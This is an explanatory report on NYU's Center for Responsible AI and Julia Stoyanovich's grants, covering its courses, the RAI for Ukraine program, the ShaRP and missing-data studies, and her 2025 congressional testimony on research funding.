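Stoyanovich founded NYU's Center for Responsible AI in 2020, three years after the BIGDATA award began. The *Center for Responsible AI Brochure* divides the Center's work into research, teaching and policy. The research covers many of the same topics as the earlier grants, including data engineering, fairness, transparency and privacy. The Center runs courses for professionals and the public, and advises governments and companies on using AI.

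### Who pays for the Center

NSF money reaches the Center through its members' projects. The newest grant, ER2, went to NYU for a project that Stoyanovich leads. The Center's home page, *Welcome to the Center for Responsible AI at New York University*, announced it as funding for her and a colleague.

Neither the home page nor the brochure mentions an NSF award to the Center as an institution. The university's short description, NYU Tandon's *Center for Responsible AI*, names no funder. Such an award may still exist, and NSF's award database would show whether it does.

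A project grant pays for particular work over a fixed period, and a student paid from it needs other funding when it ends. A center grant can pay for shared staff and for activities that don't belong to any one project.

NSF funds a similar center elsewhere. Ohio State University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)* describes a partnership with Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers that won a 2025 award from NSF's program for joint university and industry centers. Ohio State says CRAIG is the only one of the program's more than 80 active centers that works exclusively on responsible AI and its governance. If so, NYU's Center has no current award from that program, though it could have one from another.

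Stoyanovich's biography in the brochure lists four supporters of her research: NSF, the Simons Foundation, Meta, and Melinda French Gates's company, Pivotal Ventures. This doesn't show that any of them funded the Center itself. Two papers from 2025 credit a Simons grant with supporting research by Ukrainian students. The brochure doesn't give the purpose or amount of the money from Meta and Pivotal Ventures. In the brochure, the Center also asks readers to fund its work or hire it for consulting and staff training, so it may have other income.

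Some federal money can also arrive indirectly. The NSF-funded Northeast Big Data Innovation Hub lists Stoyanovich as lead investigator on a seed grant for accessible AI education. A small grant that the hub passes on wouldn't normally appear in NSF's database as an award to her.

### Required courses for engineers

Stoyanovich's partner on the ER2 project is Ludovic Righetti, a robotics researcher who belongs to the Center and directs NYU's Center for Robotics and Embodied Intelligence. According to NYU Tandon, graduate students in fields related to AI and robotics will have to take new courses on responsibility, and teachers at NYU and its partner institutions will add material on it to their existing technical courses.

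Making the courses compulsory should bring in students who would never choose an ethics elective. Adding material to technical courses addresses the risk that students will learn about responsibility in one class and forget it in the next. A class on drone navigation, for example, could cover who else might use the software. NYU Tandon points out that people have adapted civilian drones for war with easily available parts and open-source code. Righetti says most universities don't teach students about such risks.

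The materials will use what the investigators call a "stakeholder-first" approach, in which students work through cases to see how a technical decision affects different groups. In the drone class, those groups might include the operator, the people living under the flight path and an army that buys the same parts.

The partners are the Technical University of Munich, Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The project will hold workshops for their staff, who can then teach the material to others. This could spread the courses cheaply, but only if attendees use them.

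The collaboration with the Stockholm institute began before the grant. Stoyanovich and Righetti both advise an initiative on AI and peace that the institute runs with the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, and their two centers held a three-day event with both organizations in May 2025.

NSF's abstract describes a planned "rigorous evaluation" of the effects on student learning, research culture and institutional norms, but doesn't specify the tests or a comparison group. Learning is the easiest of these to measure, since students can take the same test before and after a course. But if every student in a program has to take the course, the evaluators would need to compare them with an earlier class or with students at another university. Research culture is harder to measure, because engineers may change what they say in a survey without changing what they build.

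NYU's announcement and the abstract describe plans, not results. By December 2026 the project had run for 15 of its 36 months.

### The public course and the training award

The Center's public course, *We Are AI*, is taken in small groups over five 90-minute sessions. One or two members lead the discussion with materials from a free website, so the course doesn't need an expert teacher. In the first session, everyone writes a recipe for chicken noodle soup, as an example of an algorithm, and the group debates whose is best, which a parent and a café owner may judge differently. Later sessions cover hiring software and a fictional child-protection agency that uses software to assess families.

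The Center began offering the course in spring 2021 with Queens Public Library and P2PU, an open education nonprofit. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports on two later groups of librarians and other staff, with 15 people at NYU in summer 2023 and 26 at NYU Abu Dhabi that fall. Two librarians from the first group led the second.

Participants rated their own understanding before and after the course. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in the first group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the second. However, the researchers didn't test anyone's knowledge or survey a comparison group, and 11 of the 41 participants didn't complete both surveys. Most participants still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate.

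The paper credits NSF awards 1922658, 2326193 and 2312930 with supporting the work in part. Judging by their numbers, the last two date from fiscal year 2023 or later, so of the three, only award 1922658 could have paid for the first version of the course in 2021.

That award is an NSF Research Traineeship at NYU called "FUTURE: Foundations, Translation, and Responsibility for Data Science". Traineeships pay to educate groups of graduate students, who may research many subjects with many professors, so a paper may credit the award only because one of its authors was a trainee.

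Stoyanovich has co-written papers that credit the traineeship, but *We Are AI* doesn't state her role in it. She may be one of its investigators or may have supervised trainees. Until the award record shows which, the traineeship is better counted as support for NYU's students than as one of her own grants.

The course has a comic book for each session, in English, Spanish and Ukrainian. The same NSF awards may have paid for some of this, but the paper credits them for the work as a whole and doesn't mention drawing or translation. The Center also promotes *Data, Responsibly*, a separate comic series for data scientists that shares its name with Stoyanovich's research project. The brochure doesn't name a funder for either series, and the shared name is not good evidence that the BIGDATA award paid for *Data, Responsibly*.

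### The program for Ukrainian students

Four months after Russia's 2022 invasion, the Center started RAI for Ukraine, a remote research program that it runs with Ukrainian Catholic University. NYU Tandon's *Fall 2023 Responsible AI Research Program Showcase* (2023) describes the program's main goal as building research capacity in Ukraine, both in science generally and in responsible AI. Students work with mentors abroad and receive academic credit and stipends.

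By July 2025 the program had supported more than 70 students from 12 Ukrainian universities, according to UkraiNet's *Responsible AI for Ukraine* (2025). Their more than 40 projects had led to 17 peer-reviewed publications. That fall the Center chose another 40 students from nearly 90 applicants. UkraiNet counted 48 mentors, and NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* (2026) later reported more than 70.

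NYU Tandon also says the program produced a "Nature study" of the war's effect on Ukrainian higher education. This is probably the paper on the Center's publication list about the displacement of graduating high school students, which appeared in *Nature Communications*, a different journal from the same publisher.

The Simons Foundation and NSF have both supported research from the program. The credits don't show who pays the stipends or how the two funders divide the costs. The ER2 grant is also connected to Ukrainian Catholic University, but its stated purpose is to develop courses and train teachers, not to run RAI for Ukraine.

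### Explaining a place in a ranking

One paper from the program, *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), presents software of the same name that explains why a person or institution holds a particular place in a ranking. The 2018 labeling tool, Ranking Facts, described a whole list, but Pliatsika and colleagues wanted to explain individual results because the weights in a formula can be misleading.

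In their example, a college ranks eight applicants by a score that counts grades and the SAT for 40% each and an essay for 20%. Ranking the applicants by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, because each of the top six has grades and SAT scores that add up to nine, so only the essay separates them.

ShaRP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the columns of data. To find out how much an applicant's essay mattered, the software replaces some of the applicant's values with those of other applicants and records the new rank. It repeats this many times and takes the average. Suppose a different college uses only grades and an essay, and one applicant gets these results:

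| Values the software keeps | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 |
| Grades only | 4 |
| Essay only | 3 |
| Both | 2 |

If the software restores the grades first, they improve the rank by two places, from sixth to fourth. If it restores them after the essay, they improve it by one, from third to second. The contribution of the grades is the average, 1.5 places. The essay improves the rank by three places if it is restored first and by two if it is restored second, for an average of 2.5. The two contributions add up to the full difference of four places.

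For n columns, the contribution of column i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S ∪ {i})]

S stands for each possible set of the other columns, |S| is the number of columns in it, and v(S) is the average rank when the software keeps only the values in S. The first bracket weights the sets so that every order of restoring the columns counts equally. The second bracket is the number of places gained by adding column i.

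Earlier tools usually explained the score instead of the rank, and the two explanations can differ. Pliatsika and colleagues explained both for a ranking of 189 computer science departments by their publications in four areas. For Texas A&M, interdisciplinary research contributed most to the score, but research on computer systems contributed most to the rank. Theory lowered the department's score but slightly improved its rank.

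The method can also audit models that learn to rank from past examples. The researchers tested two such models on data about the sex, race and weight-lifting ability of applicants to a moving company. In one model, race moved some applicants up roughly 400 places in a list of 2,000. An adjustment meant to make the data fairer worked only near the top of the list.

Computing time is a problem because each extra column doubles the number of combinations to try. With 3,546 income records from Alaska and ten columns, an exact explanation of one person's rank took about 33 minutes. The software cut this to about 9 seconds by sampling 20 records and reusing earlier calculations. The contributions still added up almost exactly to the result they were meant to explain.

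In a user study, seven people saw explanations of rank and six saw explanations of score. The rank group answered 73% of the questions correctly and the score group 67%, a difference of little more than one question per person out of 22. With so few participants, this could easily be due to chance, and Pliatsika and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

The paper credits NSF awards 2326193 and 2312930, and says the Simons grant supported its two Ukrainian authors. Award 2312930 may be NYU's part of the later NSF project on ranking that the New Jersey Institute of Technology describes, since ShaRP fits that subject. But NSF's publications database also lists papers on privacy, recourse and AI education under that award, including one on the workshop for news professionals that also credits the CAREER award. If Stoyanovich is PI or co-PI on either of the newer awards, she has had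 more than the seven NSF grants counted so far.

### Filling in missing data

Another paper from the program, *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025), compares 15 techniques for handling incomplete records, including deleting them. The researchers ran 29,736 experiments on seven datasets with six types of predictive model. FairPrep, the 2019 testing framework, had examined the same problem on a small scale.

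The reason a value is missing affects how well a method can fill it in. Suppose five job applicants earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, and the two lowest earners leave the salary box blank. The average of the other three is $70,000. If software fills both gaps with that figure, it overstates one salary by $30,000 and the other by $20,000. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the missing value itself affects whether it is missing. The average would usually be a better guess if a clerk had lost two salaries by accident.

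In an intermediate case, the gaps depend on something the employer has recorded. For example, people with less experience may be less willing to give their salaries, and the software can use their years of experience to better estimate the missing salaries. Arif Khan and colleagues tested all three kinds of gap, separately and mixed together. They also tested what happens when the kind of gap changes between a model's training and its later use.

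In the new study, deleting incomplete records was the worst approach overall for accuracy, fairness and the stability of predictions. FairPrep's single census test could not show this as clearly. None of the methods consistently preserved fairness. Guessing missing values accurately didn't guarantee a fair model, and a model could sometimes make up for poor guesses. Methods designed for data missing not at random did badly on such data.

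More computing didn't always help either. On the largest dataset, with about 242,000 training records, the simplest method trained in less than a second and the slowest took about 29 hours. One of the newer methods took six minutes and was about as accurate as the slow ones.

The researchers created the gaps in complete datasets, which let them compare each guess with the true value. Gaps in real records may follow patterns they didn't think of. The paper credits the same two NSF awards as ShaRP, along with the Simons grant.

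### Testimony on research funding

On April 8, 2025, Stoyanovich testified before the research subcommittee of the House science committee. The hearing was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models had performed well at low cost. In written testimony, Stoyanovich recommended that Congress fully fund the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models. NSF had started a pilot version in January 2024.

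According to MeriTalk, Stoyanovich told the subcommittee that "we simply cannot compete against China" without such a resource. In her written testimony, she also called for more long-term funding of open research, graduate training and science teaching in schools. NYU Tandon's *NAIRR ‘Essential’ to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say* reports that the subcommittee's chairman had reintroduced a bill to make NAIRR permanent.

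Stoyanovich had an interest in this advice, having held NSF grants for about a decade. The Center announced the ER2 award less than four months after the hearing, so NSF was probably already considering the proposal. The introduction to the written testimony mentions the presidential award but not her grants. (The House has witnesses disclose relevant federal grants on a separate form.)

That interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and some of it would have placed new demands on grant holders. Stoyanovich wanted the government to require federally funded AI projects to disclose how they built, trained and tested their models.

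Some members of Congress were more worried about losing existing funds. TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek* reported that Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, feared "substantial cuts" to NSF and other agencies. NSF has made new grants more slowly in 2026. This is a particular risk for a center that relies on its members to win new projects as old ones end.
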